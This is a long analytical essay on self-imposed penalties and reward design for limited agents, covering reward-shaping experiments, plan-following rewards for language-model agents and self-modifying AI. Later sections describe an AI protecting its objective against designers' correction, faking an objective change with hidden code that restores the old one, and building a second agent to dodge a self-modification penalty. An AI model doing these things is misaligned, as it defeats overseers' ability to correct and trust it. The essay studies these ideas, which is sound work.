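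**Subsidies.** Carrera and colleagues estimate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would raise average attendance by as much as offering the 12-visit contract did. After subtracting the cost of the subsidy, the overall benefit would be $4.39 per member, compared with $1.21 for the contract. The contract does worse because it affects only the people who accept it, and mostly towards the end of the four weeks, when those who have put off their visits must fit them in on inconvenient days. A subsidy gives everyone the same small incentive each day. It also doesn't require people to predict their own behaviour, so those who are overconfident or make random errors in choosing cannot harm themselves by accepting it.

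But a person cannot subsidise herself, because a reward paid from her own pocket makes her no richer. An employer, insurer or government has to sponsor the subsidy, and it must pay even for visits that people would have made anyway. If the sponsor's money is scarce, this favours contracts, or taxes on the behaviour people want to avoid, over subsidies.

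## Adding penalties to the objective of a limited learning system

People who set themselves a penalty have to choose it with the same judgement it is meant to correct, and they lose something real each time they incur it. The designer of an artificial agent can avoid both problems. She can test many penalties before choosing one, and because a penalty inside a program is only a number, nobody loses anything when the agent incurs it.

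Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Designers usually make the reward a direct measure of what they want, such as one point for every parcel a robot delivers. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) separates the designer's objective from the internal reward that the agent maximises, and argues that a limited agent will often serve the designer better if the two differ.

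### The optimal reward problem

Let G(R) be an agent with internal reward R, and let V(R) be the average result, by the designer's own objective, of what that agent does in a given environment. The designer has a set of candidate rewards and looks for the one that makes V largest:

R\* = argmax V(R), over all candidates R.

The internal reward matters only through the behaviour it produces, so the best one may be very different from the designer's objective. Sorg (2011) notes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that if the designer includes her own objective among the candidate rewards, the best candidate cannot do worse than that objective. He credits the problem to Singh and colleagues, who posed it in 2009 for animals, with evolution as the designer. The 2010 paper added the claim that the benefit comes from the agent's limits.

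The guarantee assumes that the designer can find the best candidate. Sorg and colleagues searched by simulating agents with many different rewards, which takes far more computation than running one agent.

### An agent that cannot look far enough ahead

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see where the worm is, but it plans only d steps ahead.

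If the worm is more than d steps away, every move looks worthless to the bird, so it chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the bird's choices, so this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/c for repeating itself. The penalty is 1 for an action it took one step ago and 0.1 for one it took ten steps ago. A bird that avoids repeating itself searches the corridors systematically until it comes within range of the worm.

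The researchers looked for the best weights on food and repetition separately for each d. At d = 0 the bird ignores all rewards, so no weights can help. At intermediate depths the gain was large, in some cases worth at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. At d = 8 the gain disappeared. Eight steps are enough to see the next meal from anywhere on the grid, so a bird rewarded only for food already takes the best route. No change to its reward could improve that route, which is the no-gain argument again. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited.

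The same penalty also helped with a different limit. In the second experiment, the bird could look ahead without limit, but it saw a worm only when standing on its square and kept no record of which corridors it had checked. When rewarded only for food, it ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. With the penalty added and the best weights, it ate 75 per thousand steps. A bird that kept track of the corridors ate 115 per thousand.

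### The Dark Room

The Dark Room experiment is the clearest case of a useful penalty. The worm now alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the shortest path between them goes through a dark room two squares long. The bird's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. Its model assumes that where it goes next depends only on its current reading and its action, but in the dark room it also depends on which side the bird came in from. A bird rewarded only for food keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other.

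The best internal reward that the researchers found was

R = 0.267 × food − 0.963 × model error + 0.047 × novelty.

Only the ratios between the three weights matter, since doubling all three would not change which behaviour scores best. The model error is high where the bird's recent predictions have been wrong in a consistent direction. Movement in this world fails one time in ten, and a bird that expects this is not penalised for it. Over ten moves, its errors are 0.1 on each of the nine successes and −0.9 on the one failure, and they average to zero. In the dark room the errors do not cancel. The objective includes a small bonus for novelty because the bird's model is poor everywhere at first, and a bird that only avoided what it could not predict might never learn its way around.

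| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0044 |
| Rewarded only for food | 0.0138 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0895 |
| Best agent that avoids the dark room | 0.0903 |

With the penalty, the bird takes the longer route around the room and eats more than six times as much. The benchmark in the last row also avoids the room. An agent that could keep track of its position in the dark might do better still, but Sorg and colleagues do not report results for one.

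Weights found by search might work only in the world where the designer found them. To test this, the researchers tried the same bird in a second world, where a large fan blows it away from the worm. A bird rewarded only for food tried to push past the fan and ate 0.0335 worms per step. The researchers then rounded the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 and used them in both worlds. With these weights, the bird ate 0.0896 worms per step in the Dark Room and 0.0801 in the windy world, where the best possible was 0.0826. These results suggest that a penalty aimed at the agent's weakness can work in more than one place, though two small worlds with similar traps are limited evidence.

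### How far the comparison with self-binding goes

The bird's penalty is not a commitment device in the sense used so far, because the designer added it and the bird had no part in the decision. It also punishes the bird for where it goes, whatever the bird intended, rather than for failing to follow a plan. It is more like the deadlines that firms set for Laibson's employees than like the writer's 50 dollars.

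The penalty is also not burned, because the designer counts worms and loses nothing when the bird loses points. This changes how large the penalty should be. For the earlier noisy chooser, when 10% of failures were unavoidable, a burned penalty of 4 lowered the expected value from 1.32 to 1.14. If the penalty affects only the choice, the same penalty raises the value to 1.71, and larger ones raise it a little further. The designer still has a different reason for restraint, because too large a penalty can drive the agent away from things she wants it to do.

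As in the earlier analysis, a penalty helps only if the agent would otherwise err and the penalty acts through the faulty process. The penalty for repetition works on a short-sighted bird because it falls on the very next step, whereas a larger reward for a worm beyond the bird's horizon would have no effect. Someone with a longer view must also choose the penalty, and here the designer can do so. Fixed code enforces the penalty, so the bird cannot cancel it, though an agent that could edit its own reward might.

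### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding to a reward can easily backfire. Suppose a robot earns 10 for carrying a parcel from a depot through a hall to an office. If it looks only one step ahead, it expects no reward for leaving the depot. A bonus of 4 for entering the hall would make it leave, but a robot that looks further ahead would then earn the most by walking in and out of the hall forever.

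In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. Let the hall have a potential of 4 and the other places 0, and ignore discounting. The robot now gains 4 when it enters the hall and loses 4 when it leaves by either door. Looking one step ahead from the depot, it sees a gain of 4 and goes. In the hall, it sees 10 − 4 = 6 for going on and −4 for turning back, so it delivers the parcel. Walking in and out earns nothing.

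The method works because the extra terms cancel. Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, they add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence it. Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so the best one does not change.

A person could use the same idea against present bias. The writer's session took effort worth 6 and brought a later benefit of 10, which she counted as 5. Suppose a friend lent her 2 each evening she wrote and she repaid it on Friday, so that neither lost any money. She would count the later repayment as 1, so the loan would look worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her, just enough to make her work.

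However, potential-based shaping could not have saved the bird in the Dark Room. The bird already looks ahead without limit and follows the best route according to its faulty model. Ng and colleagues' result holds for any rules of movement, including those in the bird's model, so the bird would still choose the dark room unless another route had looked exactly as good. It needed a penalty that changed which route scored best.

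Sorg argues that designers choose shaping rewards without regard to the agent's limits, and that even the best shaping reward is inadequate for some agents. For an agent that plans d steps ahead, shaping amounts to adding an estimate of each plan's value beyond those d steps. Sorg found that rewards designed for the particular agent did better than such estimates in several settings, including the board game Othello.

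### When added rewards help and when they mislead

A designer still has to decide what to reward or penalise. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) offers a test for this, which compares a learning agent with an ideal one that takes full account of what it might still learn. For the ideal agent, the value of a situation has two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much its experience since then adds to that reward. For example, searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less to search, but watching television for hours may provide a lot of information without adding any value.

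Ordinary learning agents misjudge both parts. An added reward helps if it moves the agent's estimates towards the true values, and misleads the agent if it tracks something that only sometimes accompanies value. Penalties suit cases where the agent is too optimistic. For example, a designer may know that a robot learning to dribble a ball will damage itself if it bends its joints too far, and can penalise this before the robot learns it from experience.

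Rewarding surprise and penalising it can both fail in well-known ways. To make agents explore, researchers have rewarded them for reaching situations they could not predict, and found that such an agent will sit watching a television that changes channels at random. Penalising surprise keeps agents away from danger where unpredictable things tend to be harmful, but in a safe place it can leave an agent staring at a blank wall. The bird's penalty for model error is similar to a penalty on surprise. It worked because the places the bird modelled badly were also the places where it wasted time. If all the worms had been in the dark room, the bird might have starved under the same weights.

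Lidayan and colleagues also show how much depends on the form of the reward. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to its goal and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. It loses one point per step until it arrives, and an episode ends after 200 steps. The researchers tried three additions:

- A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley made the car explore more at first, but it then learned to avoid the goal and go on collecting the bonus.
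- The same distance used as a potential did no harm but did not help either, possibly because the car lost points each time it rolled back.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner, and it did not learn to avoid the goal.

The last addition depends on the car's whole history, not just its present state. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential of this kind is safe in the long run if it never falls and has an upper limit. Once the record stops rising, the agent can collect no more bonus and again does best by pursuing the real reward.

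Leaving the best behaviour unchanged does not ensure that an agent will find it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods that guarantee the best behaviour stays the same on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare. All of them hindered learning, and none beat an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus that had no such guarantee. The paper's own method, which changes the bonus only when it would alter which action is best by the real reward, did better.

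### Adjusting how far a language model commits to a plan

The designer of a planner that acts on incomplete information also has to decide how far its plans should go beyond what it has observed. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this commitment, and in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* they made it adjustable in agents built on language models. An "aggressive" planner guesses whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails. A "conservative" planner relies only on what it has seen, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room and then looks around.

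In one task, the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some planners also received statistics, such as that one room lay directly east of another 86% of the time. A hybrid planner started out aggressive and turned conservative after a certain number of failures. These are the averages per problem for one model, DeepSeek-Flash, which solved at least 99% of the problems in every case:

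| Planner | Statistics | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | No | 3.10 | 4.09 |
| Conservative | No | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| Aggressive | Yes | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 1.01 | 2.71 |

Without statistics, aggressive planning saved almost no calls and led to about three more failures per problem. With them, it saved 1.76 calls compared with conservative planning, at the price of 1.44 extra failures. (Conservative planners never received the statistics, so part of this difference comes from having better information.)

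Huang and colleagues changed the planners' behaviour through instructions rather than a penalty, but their figures show what a penalty for failed attempts ought to achieve. If the statistics are available and each failure does as much harm as f extra calls, the aggressive planner is best when f is below about 0.5, the hybrid when f is between 0.5 and 1.55, and the conservative one when f is above 1.55. A wrong click on a website may do less harm than half an extra call, while a failure in an irreversible laboratory procedure could do far more harm than two.

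The statistics in this study were exactly right for the set of problems, but real background knowledge is seldom that accurate. The models also relied on the statistics too heavily. In a version where the model wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program, Gemini 3 Flash contradicted known facts more often when it had the statistics, and sometimes reasserted a connection it had already found to be missing. A stronger commitment to the plan would make an error like this worse.

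### Training agents to follow their own plans

Other recent work makes plans part of the reward. This might be needed because, according to *From Plan to Action* (2026), programming agents choose each step from their current context rather than from the plan they received, so they drift from it. One agent was told to explore the code before reproducing a bug, but it reproduced the bug first, had to keep rewriting its test, and then made an edit that failed.

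Researchers mostly reward agents for following a plan rather than penalise them for departing from it, but both methods create the same incentive to follow the plan. *PilotRL* (2025) trains an agent to carry out plans written by a stronger model, with a reward that combines correct format, agreement with the current step of the plan, and success at the task.

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to plans that the agent writes itself. The agent answers questions that take several searches by first listing sub-questions in order and then working through them. The researchers measure how much the wording of each reasoning step overlaps with its sub-question, and the agent receives credit for this overlap only when its answer is completely wrong. An agent that leaves its plan and finds the right answer loses no reward. Similarly, the writer's friend could waive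 the 50 dollars whenever the draft was done, regardless of how the writer had spent the week.

Removing the credit for following the plan lowered the share of exactly correct answers on multi-step questions by 1.7 percentage points for one small model and 2.5 for another. How the check awarded credit mattered more. In the version that worked, an average overlap above 0.25 between the plan and the reasoning earned full credit. When Qian and colleagues let the credit rise with the overlap instead, the model began copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps.

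Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, guard against a similar trick in mathematics. Their model analyses a problem, makes a plan, then solves the problem, and it earns a reward if the plan follows from the analysis. The model could earn this reward trivially by working out the solution in the analysis and repeating it as the plan, so they penalise an analysis that contains too much calculation.

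A penalty for departing from a plan should also let the agent change the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) evaluates an agent against its revised plan if it has explicitly replanned. It also scores adherence separately from success, since an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully.

Unlike the writer's promise, these rewards change the model's parameters during training, and the model receives no penalties afterward. It does not have to notice or remember a penalty when it makes a choice, which forgetful or distracted people often fail to do. The result is more like a habit than a threat, and if the habit is bad, changing it requires more training.

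### Matching the penalty to the limit, and revising it

A language-model agent may change its plans too often, and a designer can penalise that directly. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it writes a new plan, in proportion to the plan's length. A friend could hardly enforce such a penalty on the writer for reopening a question, but here the program can detect when the agent starts a new plan. Replanning takes computation and can make an agent switch back and forth between goals. When the researchers told an untrained agent how often to plan, it did best at an intermediate frequency and worse when it planned at every step or never.

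A penalty for changing course would not suit every agent. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *HiPER* that agents trained without explicit subgoals may abandon a stage before finishing it, or keep repeating actions that don't work. At each step, their own agent either keeps its current subgoal, such as finding a cup, or switches to a new one. It uses how well the task goes afterwards to learn when to switch. Trained this way, a small model completed 97.4% of tasks in a simulated household, 6.6 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. A penalty for switching might help an agent that gives up too soon, but it could make a stuck agent repeat its failed actions for even longer. A designer should therefore find out how an agent fails before deciding what to penalise.

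She should also ask whether the agent's limitation is temporary. If the agent would eventually learn the right behaviour, but too slowly, a potential-based reward can speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best. If it would settle on the wrong behaviour however long it practised, like the bird in the Dark Room, the added term has to change which behaviour scores best. That kind of penalty is riskier because it can keep affecting the agent's behaviour after it is no longer needed.

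One way to reduce this risk is to penalise the limitation itself rather than the situation in which it appears. Suppose the designer gives the bird a sensor that works in the dark. Its model error falls towards zero, and the penalty fades without anyone removing it. If she had penalised entering the dark room instead, the bird would still take a longer route to avoid the room. The penalty for repetition does not fade in this way. A bird that can look eight steps ahead no longer needs it, but would still incur it and might take a longer route to avoid it.

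Penalties like that need regular review. The designer can run the improved agent with and without the added term, score both by her own objective, and drop the term if it no longer helps. Forbes and colleagues describe a method that phases out the added reward by multiplying it by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. The factor should reach zero early enough for the agent to unlearn any bad habits it learned from the added reward. This method suits an agent that needs help only while it is learning, unlike the bird with its old sensor, which would go back to the dark room as soon as the penalty was gone.

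## Agents that can rewrite their own objectives

The simulated bird could not change its own reward, so its designer decided which penalties it faced and when to remove them. An agent that can edit its own code could add a penalty to its objective when it expects to make mistakes, and delete the penalty later. According to the standard argument, a rational agent would not change its objective.

### Why a rational agent protects its objective

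Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from change. Such a system would judge any new goal by its present one and so reject it, like the paperclip machine described earlier.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise. At each step, their agent does something in the world and also chooses the objective or policy it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time. Whether it makes a harmful one depends on how it evaluates the future:

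| Type of agent | Whose objective it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how a rewrite will change its behaviour | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Makes no difference | Seeks to rewrite itself |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | No | May rewrite itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present self's | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. A hedonistic program makes the change because the new objective would give it a perfect score. An ignorant program is indifferent because it predicts that it will play as before either way. A realistic program predicts that it would stop trying to win, so it keeps its objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version does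 as well by the original objective as the first version would have. This is the no-gain argument applied to rewriting objectives.

A designer could also make the agent lose points whenever it rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues think this penalty is unnecessary for a realistic agent, and it might block useful edits, such as faster code that behaves the same way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on his paper, Omohundro doubts that such a penalty would work. He suggests that a system that felt something like nausea at changing its own code might build another agent to run the changed version.

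A realistic agent protects its objective, so if the designers got that objective wrong, it will resist their attempts to fix it. It may even remove its own habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because those actions usually look wasteful given its current beliefs.

### Changing an objective so that others will notice

Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. The most important one for dealing with other agents, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is adding a desire for revenge.

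Suppose a rival can attack an agent and cost it 100. Retaliating would cost the agent another 20 and recover nothing, so it would not retaliate, and the rival attacks. The agent could add a penalty of 50 for failing to retaliate. It would then hit back, and a rival who knew this would stay away. If the rival doesn't notice the change, he attacks anyway and the agent loses 120. By the agent's original objective, the change is worthwhile if the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of noticing it. (The numbers are invented.)

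Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an advanced AI would want to change its objective:

- It expects to do better by its old objective if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its objective.

They think the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but expect it to hold only when the other two do. The rival has to see that the agent's objective has changed. A plan to retaliate would not deter the rival, just as Patrick's policy of never paying did not deter his blackmailer.

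An agent could make its objective visible by publishing its code, or by letting a trusted program read the code and report only the objective. Its actions would also reveal part of its objective. But an agent would benefit more from convincingly faking a change to its objective than from making one. It might, for instance, hide code that restores the old objective later, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

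An agent's power to rewrite itself can also make its promises less believable. The agent can cheat Alice today, then tomorrow give itself a penalty for lying and win the trust of its next partner. It therefore has less to lose from a bad reputation, so Alice has less reason to trust it now. Once everyone knows the agent could add such a penalty, it looks suspicious if it doesn't.

Some of these changes work only if few agents make them. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would suffer terribly from getting less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that AIs able to make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands in this way.

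An agent can even add a penalty to its objective to trick its enemies into helping it. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies. It publicly changes its objective so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips.

An agent that changes its objective once may be drawn into changing it again. In another of their stories, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both goods equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. By their shared objective, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maker has reversed its original goal in two voluntary steps. It could have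 prevented this if, when it first changed its objective, it had added a huge penalty for any later change that was bad by its original objective. But the thumbtack maker might then have trusted it less, because its new regard for thumbtacks would have been qualified.

### Changing an objective with nobody watching

A bounded agent can satisfy the first of Miller and colleagues' conditions without the other two. Omohundro mentions an agent that deletes a part of its objective it no longer expects to use, to save memory. An agent that makes mistakes may have more to gain from rewriting its objective.

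Suppose a program chooses like the noisy chooser described earlier, and adds to its own objective a penalty of 4 for departing from the plan. Its average result, measured by its old objective, which does not include the penalty, rises from 1.46 to 1.91. The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out, because it applies only to agents that always pick the best option.

A penalty inside the objective may also be harder to cancel than the writer's 50-dollar penalty. When she asks her friend to forget about the money, she avoids paying and gives up nothing she values at that moment. A realistic program would judge the deletion by an objective that still contains the penalty. Keeping the penalty is worth 1.72 by that objective and deleting it only 0.39, because the program would depart from the plan more often without the penalty, and the current objective counts each departure as a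 loss of 4. So once the penalty has been added, the reasoning that was supposed to stop the program from changing its objective gives it a reason to keep the penalty.

A hedonistic program would delete the penalty immediately, and a realistic one might still delete it by mistake. The protection also extends to bad penalties. The bird's designer could test an outdated penalty by counting worms, but a bird that had added the penalty itself would judge the result by an objective that still included it. To use the designer's test, the bird would need to have kept its old objective and still care about it.

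### Small errors that grow

Tětek and colleagues raise the main objection to letting a bounded agent rewrite itself. An agent that generally makes slightly bad choices may also make a slightly bad choice about its next version.

They use Everitt and colleagues' model, in which the agent gets between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ. The most it can get from any point onwards is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Their agent is nearly perfect, in that the total value of what it does falls short of the best possible by at most ε. They prove that the average loss from step t onwards can nevertheless be as large as

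min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

and that some agents come close to this limit.

The formula follows from discounting. A loss of δ that starts at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The first version of the agent stays within its limit of ε as long as γ^(t−1)δ is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest average loss from that step onwards |
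|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, each version of the agent replaces itself with the next, and all of them act perfectly for the first 66 steps. From step 67 on, the agent earns nothing. Measured from step 1, the loss is only 0.0096, which is within the limit of 0.01. An agent that could not rewrite itself and always stayed within 0.01 of the best result would lose at most 0.01 from step 67 onwards.

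Greater accuracy delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. An agent whose ε is a hundred times smaller could still lose everything from step 111 onward.

The figures in the table are averages, so they are also consistent with an early disaster if it is rare enough. Suppose something happens at the first step with a probability of one in a thousand, and the agent responds by rewriting itself into a version that never earns anything again. When this happens, the agent's loss from the next step on is 9, measured at step 1, but the average loss is only 0.009.

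How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If nobody cares much about step 67, the total loss is tiny. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who care about the distant future as much as the present, but add discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. An agent that always picks what looks best to it accepts no loss by its own standards, even if its objective, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong. Zero divided by γ^(t−1) is still zero, so the agent has no reason to choose a next version that does worse by those standards, and the original mistake persists without getting larger. With γ = 0.9, an objective that is off by up to 0.01 at each step causes a loss of at most 0.2 from any step onwards. For probabilities that are off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65.

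The noisy program that would gain from adding a penalty is also the kind of agent for which rewriting its own objective is dangerous, which is a problem for self-binding. Knowing that it makes errors may not help the agent much. Tětek and colleagues point out that in their model, the agent's reasoning about its errors is prone to the same errors.

Their model assumes that the objective neither rewards nor punishes rewriting, and they leave the alternative to future work. A penalty on rewriting could help, even though a perfect agent wouldn't need one. Suppose that, until it is modified, the original program stays within ε of the best result at every step, with or without the penalty. A penalty of slightly more than ε for each rewrite would then prevent every rewrite that brings no benefit, because making one would be a larger error than the program ever makes. But the program could still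 accept a rewrite that brought a quick gain and a collapse much later. It might also avoid the penalty by building a second agent, as Omohundro feared.

### How much the assumptions matter

Tětek and colleagues' result is a worst case, and they do not suggest that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody outside corrects it.

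Today's self-modifying agents have less freedom. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a language model while the model itself stays fixed. Each rewrite still changes the agent that will propose the next one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) instructs a coding agent to make one focused change at a time and not to touch the tests or the evaluation system. If the agent obeys, people can still measure whether the new version is better.

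Outside correction works only while the agent can still learn from it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can expand the range of patterns it can represent. If its objective rewards this capacity, the agent can keep approving expansions without fitting its existing data worse. The paper proves that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if its capacity has a fixed upper limit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human feedback and argues that an agent might edit itself until corrections no longer have the intended effect. If so, some limits on rewriting have to be in place before anyone notices a problem.

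### Binding oneself before knowing enough

An agent may also bind itself competently but too early. *The Commitment Races problem* describes how an agent can influence others' behavior by committing first, which gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought things through. The results can be disastrous.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. Her opponent moves first, but he can predict perfectly how she will respond. If he foresees that she will go straight whatever he does, he will swerve, so she commits to going straight.

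The possibility that he is crazy and will go straight regardless occurs to her only when she sees him do it. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her commitment and risks a crash. If she did whatever looked best now, she would always swerve, and her commitment would have been worthless. Macé and colleagues propose that she instead ask how likely a crazy opponent should have seemed at the start, had she thought of one, and follow the plan that would have been best given that probability. Her expected loss is 10 times that probability if she goes straight and 1 if she swerves, so she should keep her commitment if the probability is below 10% and drop it if it is higher.

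A commitment like this still binds her, but less tightly. Suppose the right probability of a crazy opponent is 20%. A normal opponent knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, so he drives straight to make her think of them. She now gets −1 against either kind of opponent. With an unbreakable commitment, she would get 0 against a normal opponent and −10 against a crazy one, or −2 on average, so the revisable commitment is better even though opponents can exploit it. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both immune to this kind of exploitation and the best plan from the outset, and they prefer the best plan.

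In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The authors replied that an agent that knows its awareness is limited when it commits can sensibly defer to a later self who is aware of more. That seems right as long as the later self differs only in being better informed, but the writer's later self may also be tired and looking for an excuse.

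The tired writer would have some room to find one. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that rationality constrains our response to a new possibility much less than our response to new evidence. Suppose the right probability of a crazy opponent in the game is 5%, but Alice settles on 20% when she first thinks of him. She then swerves every time and gets −1, whereas keeping her commitment would have given her −0.5 on average.

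If the writer discovers on Wednesday that the archive she needs has closed, she can fairly say that she would have made an exception for this on Monday if she had thought of it. She can't say the same about the idea that two days will be plenty, because she did think of it on Monday and set the penalty to guard against it. But if she decides for herself what counts as new, she can escape the penalty by inventing a good excuse, so it deters her only as much as the effort of inventing one. It would be safer to let her friend decide whether she would have made the exception.

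Never revising a commitment also has drawbacks. Abram Demski, in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines a reliable predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, he pays you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. The coin lands tails, and you pay. The next week he returns with the same offer about the same toss, and he plans to do so forever. An agent that always acts on its starting probabilities keeps paying. Demski thinks real agents are still working out which starting probabilities to trust, so they need a way to learn that their commitments rested on bad ones.

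Macé and colleagues list three reasons why an open-minded agent might still want to make a commitment unrevisable. Reconsidering may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond better to a commitment that cannot change. The first two are familiar reasons for a bounded agent to bind itself, and they apply even when no other agent is involved.

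### Self-binding that nobody planned

Penalties in an objective can also lead an agent to bind itself when neither it nor its designer intended it. Armstrong's robot, for example, incurs a penalty for any increase or decrease in its ability to reach a red button. The penalty is meant to limit side effects, but it led the robot to block some of its own moves on the way to a blue button.

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, the robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue one takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching a button by 0.8. The robot's ability to reach the red button is then worth 0.8⁷ = 0.21 at the start and 0.8³ = 0.51 at the closest point. It loses 0.30 on the way in and another 0.30 on the way out, for a total of 0.60. A detour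 of 46 steps would take it far from the red button and back, for a total loss of 0.42 and a long delay. If it first blocks its own moves towards the red button for long enough, its ability falls to almost nothing. The total loss is then only 0.21, even on the direct route. (Armstrong gives the distances, and the factor of 0.8 is an illustration.)

The designer wanted the robot to leave its abilities much as they were, but the robot has disabled one of them. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traces the problem to the penalty's definition. The penalty depends on the most the robot could achieve towards the red button with the actions available to it, so the robot can change the penalty by removing actions. If the penalty depended only on the state of the world, the robot would have no reason to restrict its later choices.

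Armstrong finds that even this solution is partly a matter of wording. The robot could put itself in a state where the command to go south has the same effect as standing still. It would formally have the same actions as before but be just as unable to go south.

A reader suggests in a comment that something outside the robot calculate the penalty as if the robot had never restricted itself. The robot would then gain nothing by blocking its own moves. But if the calculation took the robot's restrictions into account, the robot might not need to block anything. It could announce that it will always follow the plan with the smallest penalty, and the penalty would disappear if the calculation treated the announcement as true.
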